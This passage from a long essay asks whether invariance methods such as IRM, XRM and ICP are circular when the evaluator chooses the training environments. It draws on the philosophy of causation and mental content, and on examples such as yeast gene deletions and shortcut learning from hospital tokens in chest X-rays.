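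An evaluator can test the bet for a particular task by labelling some examples on which the easy feature and competing features predict different labels. She must apply the concept to those examples but need not define it. Having the labelled examples also reduces her need for environment inference, since, as Pezeshki and colleagues note, a small set of examples with annotated environments is enough to retrain the last layer of a network and get very good worst-group accuracy.

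Even so, the presupposition is much weaker than a description of the concept. Someone who applies XRM to bird photographs assumes that whatever the networks learn first is not what she means by a waterbird, but she need not know that it will be the water. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no environment labels, and it separated planes against blue skies and deer on green landscapes from less typical pictures of each. Someone who had never thought about the sky could learn from these groups that her classifier depends on it. She would then have to decide whether the sky is part of her concept of a plane, and if it is, she should keep the classifier she trained with ERM.

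## When a presupposition makes a method viciously circular

A procedure is viciously circular when only someone who already has its answer could justify its inputs. Someone who applies XRM presupposes that the feature her networks learn first is not the one she wants. That alone doesn't count against the method, because using any method requires presupposing something. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature presupposes that mercury expands steadily with heat. Physicists worked out how mercury behaves without knowing anything about this patient, so her reading is not circular. It would be circular if she could trust the thermometer only after finding out the patient's temperature some other way.

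Philosophers have argued over when a presupposition makes a method viciously circular in debates about causes, the content of thoughts, and objectivity. The complaint in each debate resembles premise 4 of the circularity charge.

### Woodward on interventions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines a cause as something one could use to change its effect. More exactly, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or its probability distribution while the other variables in the set stay fixed.

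Not every way of changing $X$ counts as an intervention. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and then sets the barometer's needle by hand to match. The needle will still predict storms, although moving it does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* pairs this case with one about a drug that has no effect of its own. Patients who take it recover more often, but only because of the placebo effect of receiving treatment.

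Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions. A variable $I$ is an intervention variable for $X$ with respect to $Y$ if and only if:

1. $I$ causes $X$.
2. For some values of $I$, $X$ depends on $I$ alone and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.
4. $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ that acts by a path bypassing $X$.

The drug trial violates condition 3. The experimenter who sets the needle to match the air pressure violates condition 4. If she set it by drawing lots instead, she would satisfy condition 4, and the needle would stop predicting storms.

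Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes, but he argues that this isn't viciously circular because the definitions concern different causal relations. To recognise an intervention $I$ on $X$, the experimenter must know whether $I$ causes $X$, whether $I$ reaches $Y$ by another route, and whether $I$ is correlated with other causes of $Y$. She doesn't have to know whether $X$ causes $Y$, which is what she is running the experiment to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people do learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to explain if they had to know the result before they could recognise an intervention.

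This reply would not work for every definition. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines an intervention on $X$ as a change that replaces the mechanism producing $X$ and leaves all other mechanisms undisturbed. If $X$ causes $Y$, the mechanism connecting them is one of those that must be left undisturbed. According to the encyclopedia, using Pearl's definition to say what it is for $X$ to cause $Y$ therefore risks circularity. Both definitions refer to causes, but only Pearl's seems to require information about the relation under investigation.

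### An endless series of interventions

In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, the philosopher Michael Baumgartner finds Woodward's reply unsatisfactory. He accepts that the two definitions are informative, but argues that nobody could discover a cause by applying them. To establish that $I_1$ is an intervention on $X$, one must first establish that $I_1$ causes $X$, which by Woodward's definition requires an intervention $I_2$ on $I_1$. Recognising $I_2$ as an intervention requires $I_3$, and so on. Condition 3 starts another regress, because checking that $I_1$ has no separate route to $Y$ requires holding $X$ fixed with a further intervention, which one must also recognise as an intervention. Nobody could then determine in a finite number of steps whether even two variables are causally connected.

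According to Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Woodward accepts that causal tests need earlier causal knowledge and thinks this is true of every method of causal reasoning. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "No causes in, no causes out" would fit his view. Gijsbers and de Bruin object that this leaves unexplained how anyone acquired a first piece of causal knowledge. They suggest that people begin with a cruder notion of cause, drawn from the experience of doing one thing and thereby bringing about another. A child can apply this notion without any theory of interventions. It works badly for things that nobody can do, such as causing an earthquake, so people later replace it with something like Woodward's notion, which keeps most of the earlier judgments and extends them.

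The objection also depends on what a theory is for. Gijsbers and de Bruin quote another critic, de Regt, who thinks Woodward's reply works for a theory of how to test causal claims but fails for a theory of what they mean. An evaluator who divides X-ray scans by hospital is running a test, not defining pneumonia as whatever stays stable across hospitals. She can learn how the hospitals make diagnoses by talking to their doctors, without running another invariance test. The regress would be a greater threat to someone who thought invariance was the only way to establish anything.

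### Dretske's learning period

A second debate is about what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. Some philosophers hold that a thought is about horses because horses cause it. Suppose seeing a horse triggers a certain symbol in someone's mind, and one dark night a cow triggers the same symbol. Intuitively, she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if the symbol is about whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It also arises for a network that answers "cow" to both cow-shaped animals and green fields. We can't tell from its answers whether it is detecting cows badly or detecting "cow or green field" perfectly.

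Fred Dretske proposed a solution in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). During a learning period, someone ensures that the signals reaching the learner are strong enough to carry the right information, for example that the animal in front of her is a horse. The symbol acquires its content in those conditions. Later, a weaker signal from a cow may trigger the symbol and produce a false thought.

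Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". He sees no principled way to say when learning ends, and he says the account couldn't explain how innate information might be false. His main objection is that if a cow on a dark night triggers the symbol a day after the learning period ends, a similar cow would presumably have triggered it just before the period ended. No such cow appeared, but on Dretske's theory possible cases count as well as actual ones. The learner's symbol was therefore correlated with "horse or cow on a dark night" all along, so her later thought is true.

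Dretske could answer that a teacher would have corrected the learner if she had responded to the cow. But then the symbol would get its content from the teacher's intentions rather than from its correlation with horses. Fodor rejects this answer because the theory is meant to explain how thoughts can be about things, and a teacher's intentions are already about things.

It doesn't help to say that a symbol is about whatever causes it in normal conditions. Fodor considers the coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with temperature. The diameter tracks the air temperature if his body temperature is constant, and his body temperature if the air temperature is constant. He sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of these and that the other is a background condition. We can make that distinction for a thermometer because we know what it is for. Fodor thinks that natural functions,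 which nobody intended, might provide a similar distinction for minds.

Much as with the coin, something other than the archive of 10,000 cards has to determine whether shape errors or colour errors should stay constant.

### Boghossian on ideal conditions

In *Naturalizing Content*, Paul Boghossian argues against every theory that fixes what a symbol is about by describing ideal conditions in which only the right thing can cause the symbol. The description must not mention meaning or content, because the theory is meant to explain them. He argues that no such description would succeed, and that nobody could show that one had.

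Boghossian first imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water in a way detectable only in gravitational fields too strong for any human to survive. Any conditions people can reach that let water cause the thought "water" also let ABC cause it. The theory therefore implies that the thought is about water or ABC. Boghossian finds this implausible even if traces of ABC exist in our lakes and rivers, since we would regard the ABC as an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold.

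In the second argument, someone sees a currawong in Australia, believes that no currawongs live there, and concludes that the bird is a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any thought. Ideal conditions for thoughts about magpies would have to exclude every belief that could mislead the thinker, and the list of such beliefs is endless. To check that the conditions exclude a particular belief, a theorist would also have to know what gives a belief its content, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

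Fodor later tried to do without ideal conditions. On his newer account, "cow" means cow even though cats sometimes cause people to use the word, because cats could not cause this unless cows did, whereas cows could cause it without cats. To decide which connection depends on the other, one has to compare how close different imaginary worlds are to ours. Boghossian objects that physical closeness can give the wrong result. Suppose a slight change to the human nose would let us recognise a substance that resembles water, while recognising water itself would take much larger changes. A world in which only the look-alike causes the thought "water" might then be physically closer than one in which only water does. To get the intended result, one would have to give extra weight to people's intention to use the word for water, which is a fact about content. An evaluator who looks for features that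 survive small or natural changes has a similar problem, because she must decide which changes are small.

### How far the comparison goes

In causal theories of content, ideal conditions must remove every cause of a symbol except the one that gives it its content. Similarly, a good partition into training environments must make every rival feature vary while the intended concept keeps its relation to the label. Both seem to require a list of what to exclude, and so some idea of what to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* says that attempts to separate the right causes from the others "threaten to smuggle in semantic elements". Critics of invariance methods say much the same about evaluators who build their own concept into the partition.

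Boghossian's arguments also have counterparts in machine learning. ABC corresponds to a feature, such as stroke width, that predicts the label equally well in every environment anyone can collect. The endless list of misleading beliefs corresponds to the problem Rosenfeld and colleagues identified of having more unwanted features than environments.

But these philosophers had a stricter task than the evaluator. They wanted to explain how anything can be about anything, so they could not rely on any fact about content. The evaluator can already think about cows and does not have to explain how. Someone who corrects a learner by saying "that isn't a cow" is doing what labellers do, and Fodor's objection to the teacher does not apply.

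The evaluator may also mention the intended concept when she defends her partition. Suppose she says that radiologists at all five hospitals follow the same guidelines for diagnosing pneumonia. Her reason contains the word "pneumonia", but she could confirm it without being able to recognise any sign of pneumonia on a scan. Boghossian's objection to describing ideal conditions without mentioning content therefore doesn't show that she must know which features make up the concept.

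His point about certainty applies to her in a weaker form. She can't list every rival, so she can't be certain that her environments expose them all. But testing for the likely rivals still gives her some evidence, just as a chemist can learn something about a sample by testing for likely impurities without listing every possible one.

### Objectivity and admissible transformations

Under Nozick's definition in *Invariances* (2001), whether a fact is objective depends on which transformations are admissible. For example, suppose a lamp flashes twice, ten seconds apart by a clock beside it, while an observer travels past at 60% of the speed of light. For her, the flashes are 10 seconds and 6 light-seconds apart in Newton's physics, but 12.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds apart in Einstein's.

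Elapsed time is thus the same for both observers under Newton's transformations but not under Einstein's. The square of the time minus the square of the distance is the same for both only under Einstein's. It is $10^2 - 0^2 = 100$ for the observer beside the lamp. For the moving observer, it is $10^2 - 6^2 = 64$ under Newton's transformations and $12.5^2 - 7.5^2 = 100$ under Einstein's. As with the cards, changing the transformations changes which quantity is stable.

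The choice between these transformations determined which quantities counted as objective, but physicists based it on evidence, not on which quantity they wanted to keep. Lopez-Paz quotes the physicist Max Born, who says that experience showed the older transformations to disagree with the facts.

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen holds that isolating the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to fixing its transformations. This may seem to favour critics of invariance methods, who could infer that anyone who has fixed the transformations has already isolated the features and merely described them differently.

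However, a complete account of the relevant features is equivalent to the complete set of transformations, and an evaluator has only a few environments. The physicist Eugene Wigner, whom Lopez-Paz also quotes, observes that illumination doesn't affect how a body falls. People could discover this by dropping stones in daylight and in the dark, without knowing the law of falling bodies. They would then know that the law doesn't depend on light, but not what it does depend on.

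### Correcting both together

Nozick says that scientists work out the facts and the transformations together. On his account, they have a theory, a list of transformations and a list of basic properties, and they may revise any of these until all three fit. New facts can then upset the fit and force another revision. The process begins with observed phenomena and with the invariances that evolution has shaped people to notice. Like the child's first notion of cause, these starting points can be corrected later.

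Lopez-Paz maps IRM onto this scheme, with the environments as the transformations and the predictor as the theory. But IRM adjusts only the representation and the classifier, so a person or another algorithm would have to revise the environments.

A good fit between partition and concept does not show that either is correct. Suppose two people sort the same box of untagged cards by hand, one guided by her belief that colour is irrelevant and the other by her belief that shape is. Each person's partition fits her concept perfectly, so neither has any reason to revise, and they could repeat the procedure forever without agreeing. Successive correction works only if further evidence could conflict with the partition or the concept, as measurements conflicted with Newton's account of time.

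For example, suppose a radiologist divides scans by hospital, and the method rejects a shadow in the lung that she had taken for a sign of pneumonia. She reads the hospitals' guidelines and finds that one hospital records pneumonia from fever and cough alone, before anyone looks at a scan. She removes that hospital, and the shadow is stable across the rest. Her reason for removing it would have been just as good if the shadow had been stable from the start. But she looked for a fault only because she disliked the result, so she should examine the other hospitals just as carefully. If she had instead removed hospitals one by one until the method accepted the shadow, she would have fitted the partition to her opinion.

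### A test for partitions

These debates suggest that a partition is not viciously circular if someone could know what justifies it without knowing which features make up the intended concept. If only a person who knows the features could justify it, the method's result gives no independent support to that person's view of the concept.

The test applies to the justification, regardless of what the evaluator knows. The biologist who defends a partition by camera site may know what a waterbird looks like, but someone who had never seen one could still check where her team put the cameras. The test does not address the smuggling charge.

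The same partition can also be circular with respect to one feature and informative about another. When an evaluator builds environments to expose gender, as in the biographies experiment, she learns nothing about whether gender belongs to the concept. But the method may also reject the name of a college, and she may discover that almost all of its students were women. She could draw the partition without knowing anything about the college. Woodward makes the same distinction when he allows an experimenter to use any causal knowledge except knowledge of the relation she is testing.

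### Applying the test to partitions A and B

Partitions with identical counts can differ in whether they pass the test. If someone draws partition A by hand and offers the result as evidence that shape is the intended feature, she has to explain why she varied colour and not shape. Her only reason is that colour does not belong to the concept. Since the cards have only two features, knowing that amounts to knowing the answer, so the partition fails the test. The hand-drawn version of B fails for the corresponding reason.

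The office tags can pass the test. The archivist trusts them because the offices use identical sorting machines, and a mechanic who had never seen a card could confirm this from the service records. The same reason would support the tags in both A and B, whichever feature the method then selects. If the archivist knew nothing about the offices, the tags would be the same, but there would be no justification to test.

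Now suppose the archivist has no service records and tries to find out from the cards whether the machines are alike. Under B, the shape errors would suggest that the machines differ, while the colour errors would suggest that they are alike. She can't choose between these comparisons without knowing which feature the machines read, so a justification based on either comparison fails the test.

A justification can pass the test and still be false. B's counts can also come from two machines that read digits, one less accurately than the other. If the archivist relies on service records that wrongly describe the machines as equally well maintained, her reasoning is not circular, but the method will select colour even though the machines read digits. A mechanic could discover the error by finding a worn part in one machine, without knowing whether the machines read digits or colours.

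## Causal and temporal order as a ground for the partition

The archivist could trust her office tags because a mechanic could inspect the machines. Evaluators seldom have such a check, but they often know the order of events. For example, they may know that a camera was in place before anyone labelled its pictures, or that a pupil lived at an address before she took a degree. Given some further assumptions, knowing this order can justify a partition, and evaluators can know it without knowing which features are causes.

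### How ICP reaches its answer

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced ICP for data with a list of named variables. ICP tests every subset of the list, including the empty set. In the faster of their two versions, it fits one regression of the label on the subset, using the pooled data, and compares the errors between environments. If the average or the spread of the errors differs by more than chance would explain, ICP rejects the subset. It then returns the variables that all the surviving subsets share:

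$$\hat{S}(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S, \qquad P\big(\hat{S}(\mathcal{E}) \subseteq S^*\big) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The second formula is the guarantee. $S^*$ is the set of the label's direct causes, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability that the test rejects an invariant set. If no environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes, $S^*$ is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it does, $S^*$ is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only direct causes. Mistakes about other sets can then make the answer less informative, but they can't add a false cause.

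With only one environment, ICP identifies no causes, because the label's distribution can't differ from itself and so ICP can't reject the empty set. Ignoring sampling error, adding an environment can only rule out more sets of variables, so it can only add to the variables that all the remaining sets share. Merging two environments can only remove variables from that shared group. A poor grouping can therefore make ICP miss causes, but it won't make ICP report false ones as long as no environment interferes with the label itself.

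Peters and colleagues tried the method on yeast, where they could check its results. They had measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. Ordinary yeast formed one environment and the deletion strains formed the other. Before testing whether one gene influences another, they set aside the strain that lacked the first gene and any strain that lacked the second. They then checked whether deleting the first gene had pushed the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range.

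ICP predicted eight pairs that could be checked, and six were right. Random guesses would have been right about 9% of the time, and no other method got more than two right among its eight strongest predictions. ICP was set to allow only a 1% chance of even one false prediction, so the two apparent errors suggest that an assumption failed or that the check missed a real effect. Still, drawing this partition required knowing only which strains lacked a gene, not what any gene does.

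### Splitting on what came before the label

In the yeast data, experimenters created the second environment by deleting genes. Peters and colleagues also explain how to divide data in which nobody intervened. One chooses a variable $U$ that the label does not influence, for instance because $U$ came before the label, and splits the data by $U$ or any function of it.

To see why this works, write the label as $Y = f(X_{S^*}, \varepsilon)$, where $X_{S^*}$ stands for its direct causes and $\varepsilon$ for its noise. In a structural causal model without cycles, each variable has its own noise, independent of the rest. Since the label influences neither $U$ nor its own causes, one could compute all of them from the other noise terms without using $\varepsilon$. They are therefore jointly independent of $\varepsilon$. Now fix the direct causes at some value $x$. The label is then $f(x, \varepsilon)$,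 and learning $U$ gives no information about $\varepsilon$, so

$$P(Y \mid X_{S^*} = x,\ U = u) = P(Y \mid X_{S^*} = x).$$

This is an instance of the local Markov property, which states that a variable is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes are known. The direct causes therefore have the same relation to the label in every environment defined by $U$. The derivation does not require knowing which variables those causes are. If the label influenced $U$, however, $U$ could carry information about $\varepsilon$, and the argument would fail.

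Suppose the first process produced the 10,000 cards, so a machine read the digit and chose the bin, and a clerk then added a coloured sticker. The stickers come from two dye batches, each used on half the cards, and a supplier printed the batch number on each card before it reached the machine. In one batch, the red and green are dull enough that clerks confuse them on 20% of cards, compared with 10% in the other. Splitting the cards by batch number gives partition A.

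Suppose also that visitors to the archive file a complaint whenever a card's digit doesn't match its bin. They file 2,500 complaints, one for each card the machine put in the wrong bin. Complaints are a consequence of the label, and they identify all of the label noise.

| Group of cards | Number | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | In bin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dye batch | 5,000 | 75% | 80% | 50% |
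| Second dye batch | 5,000 | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| No complaint | 7,500 | 100% | 85% | 50% |
| Complaint | 2,500 | 0% | 85% | 50% |

If the archivist splits by complaint, colour is stable and shape is maximally unstable, so IRM classifies by colour. She can avoid this mistake by noticing that complaints arrive after the sorting. She doesn't need to know what the visitors complain about or what the machine reads. Likewise, she can defend the split by batch without suspecting that dull dye confuses the clerks.

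Sorting the cards without looking at the labels isn't enough. The archivist might sort them by sticker colour, which she can see without opening a bin. But the clerk chose the sticker to show the bin, so colour is also a consequence of the label. A high digit is in bin 1 about 94% of the time among red cards and about 35% of the time among green cards, so the relation between shape and bin is again unstable.

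The same rule applies when an algorithm creates the partition. Bühlmann notes that ICP still protects against false causes if the algorithm uses only variables that the label does not influence. His standard example is data collected over time, which an algorithm can split into blocks of consecutive dates. EIIL and XRM create their partitions by comparing predictions with labels, so this guarantee does not cover them. They may still produce good partitions, as EIIL did on Colored MNIST, because the rule is sufficient but not necessary.

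### Why ICP says nothing about the dye batches

Although the batches form a valid partition, ICP returns the empty set. Of the four sets it tests, colour fails, and so do shape and colour together. Shape passes, but so does the empty set, because half the cards in each batch are in bin 1. ICP returns only the variables shared by every set that passes, and these two sets share none.

The archivist can still conclude that colour is not a direct cause of the label, since the true set of causes survives with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and neither surviving set contains colour. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) reason similarly in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*. If the direct causes must be either variables 1 and 3 or variables 2 and 3, then variable 3 is a cause and so is one of the other two, even if nobody can tell which.

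The archivist needs to assume that the label depends on at least one of the recorded features to conclude "shape" from "not colour". IRM selects shape because it favours low error, which rules out a predictor that ignores the card. This adds little to what the order of events already supports when there are only two features, but it adds a lot when there are more, because IRM will also use a feature like stroke width if it happens to be stable and predictive. ICP would not report stroke width as a cause on those grounds.

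ICP would select shape if the batches also differed in their digits. Suppose 60% of the cards in the first batch and 40% in the second had high digits. Then 55% of the first batch and 45% of the second would be in bin 1. The empty set would fail the invariance test, and only shape would remain.

### What order leaves open

A variable that came before the label can still produce a bad partition. It may affect the label by a route the recorded features don't capture, or a hidden factor may affect both. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore require that the splitting variable be neither a consequence nor a direct cause of the label. Peters and colleagues add that the split must not depend on hidden variables that affect the label. The office tags fail when one sorting machine is worn, because a card's office comes before its label but also directly affects it.

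In real cases, someone has to judge whether a split meets these conditions. Peters and colleagues studied 4,739 American school pupils, with the label recording whether each one went on to earn a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from the nearest four-year college. ICP tested 8,192 sets of variables and kept 1,565. It identified two variables with effects clearly different from zero, without anyone having to pick them out in advance. A high score on an achievement test made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely.

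Distance to college came before the degree, but Peters and colleagues also had to assume that it did not directly influence the degree. One could doubt this, because a pupil who lives near a college can save money by staying at home. Parents who value education may also choose to live near a college, and their values would then affect both the distance and the degree. Unlike with yeast, Peters and colleagues had no experiment to check their answer against.

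Heinze-Deml and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for the causes of national fertility rates. They considered nine candidates, including infant mortality, income and schooling, and split the countries by continent. A country's birth rate doesn't determine its continent, but the continent may affect births in ways the nine variables don't capture. The researchers call their choices "debatable". Their analysis supported a causal role for child mortality, which earlier work had also found.

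The evaluator now needs to know something about how the label arises, but this does not bring back premise 4. She needs to know about the splitting variable and whether the list of candidates is complete enough, not which candidates are causes. She could believe that continents matter only through the recorded conditions without knowing whether mortality or schooling drives the birth rate. Woodward's experimenter uses the same kind of knowledge when she rules out other routes from her intervention to the effect.

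ICP also tends to fail safely when these beliefs are wrong. Bühlmann explains that if the environments influence the label directly, then given enough data ICP will normally reject every set and so name no causes, which can also serve as a warning. If there are hidden common causes, ICP may return indirect causes along with direct ones, but the probability that it returns any variable with no influence on the label is still at most $\alpha$. Both results assume faithfulness, roughly that effects don't cancel out exactly.

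The worn machine happens to violate faithfulness. It changes how often cards go into the wrong bin, but half the cards still end up in bin 1 because there are equal numbers of errors in each direction, so colour and the empty set both pass. ICP still returns nothing, because the two sets have no variable in common, but IRM returns colour. An evaluator who relies on IRM needs to be surer of her assumptions than one who relies on ICP.

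Order also offers some protection when an evaluator tries several partitions and keeps the one she likes. Suppose the biologist has a list of named measurements instead of bird pictures, and that camera site, year and photographer all meet the conditions for a valid split. If she runs ICP once with each and sets $\alpha$ to 5% divided by three, there is at least a 95% chance that all three answers contain only direct causes. This guarantee holds whichever answer she reports. She can also combine the answers, because valid answers may add to each other but can't conflict. The two people who sorted the cards by hand to suit their own beliefs had no such way to resolve their disagreement.

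### Splits that vary nothing useful

A valid partition can be useless, as a random split is. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives a less obvious example, in which variables 1 and 2 together form one invariant set and variable 3 alone forms another. Their intersection is empty, even though some invariant sets predict the label. The paper attributes such failures to environments that act on too few variables or on uninformative ones.

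According to Peters and colleagues, how much a difference between environments reveals depends on which variable it changes. Changing a variable unconnected to all the others reveals nothing, and changing an effect of the label, as the dye batches do, only rules out that effect as a direct cause. Changing a direct cause can reveal much more. They proved that in linear models where one direct cause is influenced by all the others, a single intervention on that cause is almost always enough to identify every direct cause, even if nobody knows which variable the intervention changed.

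Patel measured the overlap between the returned set and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, as the environments shifted the direct causes less. The overlap fell from 0.41 when the environments shifted the causes to 0.15 when they shifted them weakly, and to 0.03 when they did not shift them. In the last case, the method usually returned almost nothing rather than a wrong set.

Premise 3 of the circularity charge requires the rival features to vary, but an evaluator using ICP doesn't need to know beforehand that they do. If ICP's assumptions hold, a non-empty answer is evidence that the environments differed in a useful way, and an empty answer doesn't commit her to any conclusion. She can therefore choose a split based on when its variable was fixed and find out afterwards whether the split was informative. IRM doesn't provide this evidence, because it returns a classifier whether or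 not the environments differed usefully.

However, the guarantee depends on the statistical test as well as the partition. Patel tried several tests on sets that were invariant by construction, aiming for a 5% false rejection rate. One plausible design rejected 49% of them in a linear simulation, and another rejected all of them. Even with the test Patel adopted, ICP's intersection rule returned three false causes over eight runs with 1,000 examples, because the test had sometimes rejected the true set. It returned none over eight runs with 2,000 examples. Large differences between environments make a partition informative, but they also make some tests worse.

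### Is the label a cause or an effect?

Order can also lead an evaluator to the label's direct causes when she wants something else. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a conversation between two invented students, Eric and Irma, who disagree about whether images cause their labels. Irma cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is "anticausal", meaning that the pixels are an effect of the label. The digit the writer had in mind led to the marks on the paper. Eric replies that most image classifiers predict what a human annotator wrote after looking at the picture, so the pixels are a cause of the label.

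Both can be right because they concern different labels. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray is an effect of the image, while the result of a biopsy on the same patient is an effect of the tumour, which also influenced the image.

If the label is an annotation, its direct causes are whatever in the picture influenced the annotators. If they identified blurry animals by the grass, then grass is a direct cause of the label, and partitioning the photographs by date could lead ICP to include grass. That result would be correct about the label's causes, but it would not suit an evaluator who wanted a classifier that used only the animal.

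If the label is the animal's actual species, no feature of the picture is a direct cause of it, so ICP should return the empty set no matter how many environments the researcher collects. IRM may still select shape, but only if the ratio of cows to camels is the same in every environment. Suppose 90% of cows and 10% of camels look cow-shaped in a photograph. A cow-shaped animal is then a cow 90% of the time where half the animals are cows, but only about 69% of the time where a fifth are. Shape therefore fails IRM's invariance test, even though cows look the same in both places and each place existed before the photograph was taken. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because its two labels are about equally common in every environment.

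For species labels, the evaluator could instead check whether animals of a given species look the same everywhere, since 90% of cows are cow-shaped in both places. Arjovsky and colleagues note that methods of this type could also solve Colored MNIST, but would fail if the mix of digits changed. In the card example, changing that mix changes the makeup of each bin. When 60% of the digits are high in one batch and 40% in the other, a high digit is in bin 1 75% of the time in both, but high digits make up about 82% of bin 1 in the first batch and 67% in the second.

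So before the evaluator can say what should stay the same, she has to know whether her labels came from people looking at the images or from the things in front of the camera. She can usually learn this from whoever produced the labels, without knowing which features of an image distinguish a cow from a camel.

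## The origin of the data and the declared use as grounds

The people who produced a dataset can often tell the evaluator which writer, hospital, country or year each example came from, and she can use that record to divide the data into environments. Alternatively, she can choose environments that match the conditions in which the classifier will be used. Neither choice requires a list of the features that make up the intended concept.

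### Who shuffles the data

Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, sums up the argument for using origin in his slides *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*: "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" Data come from different times, places and experimental settings, with different biases. Researchers then mix the records, as the compilers of MNIST did, and treat them as independent draws from a single source. On this view, the environments existed before anyone analysed the data.

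In one of Bottou's examples, a network has to detect whether someone in a picture is making a phone call. In collections of photographs, a person near a phone is usually making a call, so the network learns to detect a person near a phone. Films have a similar bias, but they also contain frames from just before and just after the call. Being near a phone therefore predicts a call less reliably in films than in photographs. An evaluator who keeps the two sources apart can see the difference, though nobody filmed the extra frames to expose a shortcut.

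A division that somebody recorded before the evaluator asked her question limits how far she can shape the result. There are 2<sup>9,999</sup> − 1 ways to sort 10,000 cards into two piles by hand, and some of them will make almost any feature look stable. If the archive recorded only the office, the year and the clerk, she has seven combinations of fields to divide the cards by, and she can't move a card to another environment merely because that card spoils the pattern.

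A division of X-ray scans by hospital can also pass the test for vicious circularity, provided the hospitals share written criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. Eric, a character in the closing dialogue of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, states a similar condition when he says that the relation between images and annotations is invariant if the annotation process is close to deterministic and the same in every environment.

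### The metal token

The well-known X-ray example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana.

The score is how often a network ranks a scan with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new scans pooled from both hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone scored 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank scans from the same hospital, and on those the network scored only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

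Zech and colleagues trained a different network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps showed that this network relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most other parts of the image also helped identify the hospital. They inferred that a network trained to detect pneumonia could use the same clues.

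They tested this by selecting sets of 20,000 scans, half from each hospital, in which 5% of the scans overall showed pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

An invariance method could still keep the token if the scans are divided by hospital. The invariance condition compares two environments only on feature values that occur in both. If the token identifies the hospital, Mount Sinai's token never appears at the NIH, so there is nothing to compare. A classifier that reads the hospital from the token and predicts that hospital's pneumonia rate is well calibrated in both environments, and its IRMv1 penalty is zero. An invariance method would reject the token only if similar tokens appeared at hospitals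 with different pneumonia rates.

A real sign of pneumonia may do worse on the test, for the same reason that a cow's shape fails it when the ratio of cows to camels varies. Suppose that at both hospitals a shadow in the lung appears in 80% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without it. Then 81% of the scans with the shadow at Mount Sinai show pneumonia, but only 9% of those at the NIH do.

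The evaluator can correct this by selecting scans so that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. If the rate is 5% at each, about 30% of the scans with the shadow show pneumonia at either hospital, and the token no longer helps predict pneumonia. To make this selection, she needs only the hospital and label of each scan. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, balancing the data this way was enough to make ordinary training work about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals.

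Records of origin have helped in other medical settings too. *DISCERN*, a 2026 paper on medical prediction, cites a study of nine intensive-care databases in which anchor regression helped predictors transfer from one database to another. Anchor regression penalises errors that vary with a recorded variable, here the source database. *DISCERN* also cites evidence that site-specific features act as shortcuts when models predict deaths.

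### Which record, and how finely?

Someone still has to choose which record to use. Mount Sinai could count as one environment or as several. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable scan came from the hospital's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward scans and 32.8% of the emergency scans. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency scans had inverted colours, so air appeared white.

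Dividing Mount Sinai by department would show that its token is not a stable predictor of pneumonia, because the same token would accompany two different rates of the disease. But the inverted colours identify the department just as the token identifies the hospital, so they could pass the same test. A finer division might rule them out too, but it would leave fewer scans in each environment and might introduce new markers. The records don't determine how finely to divide the scans.

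Origin does not help in choosing environments when it coincides with the label. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most published COVID-19 classifiers took their negative examples from a collection of scans of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the positive examples are scans of adults from elsewhere, dividing the scans by origin also divides them by label, and anything that distinguishes the two collections predicts the label perfectly.

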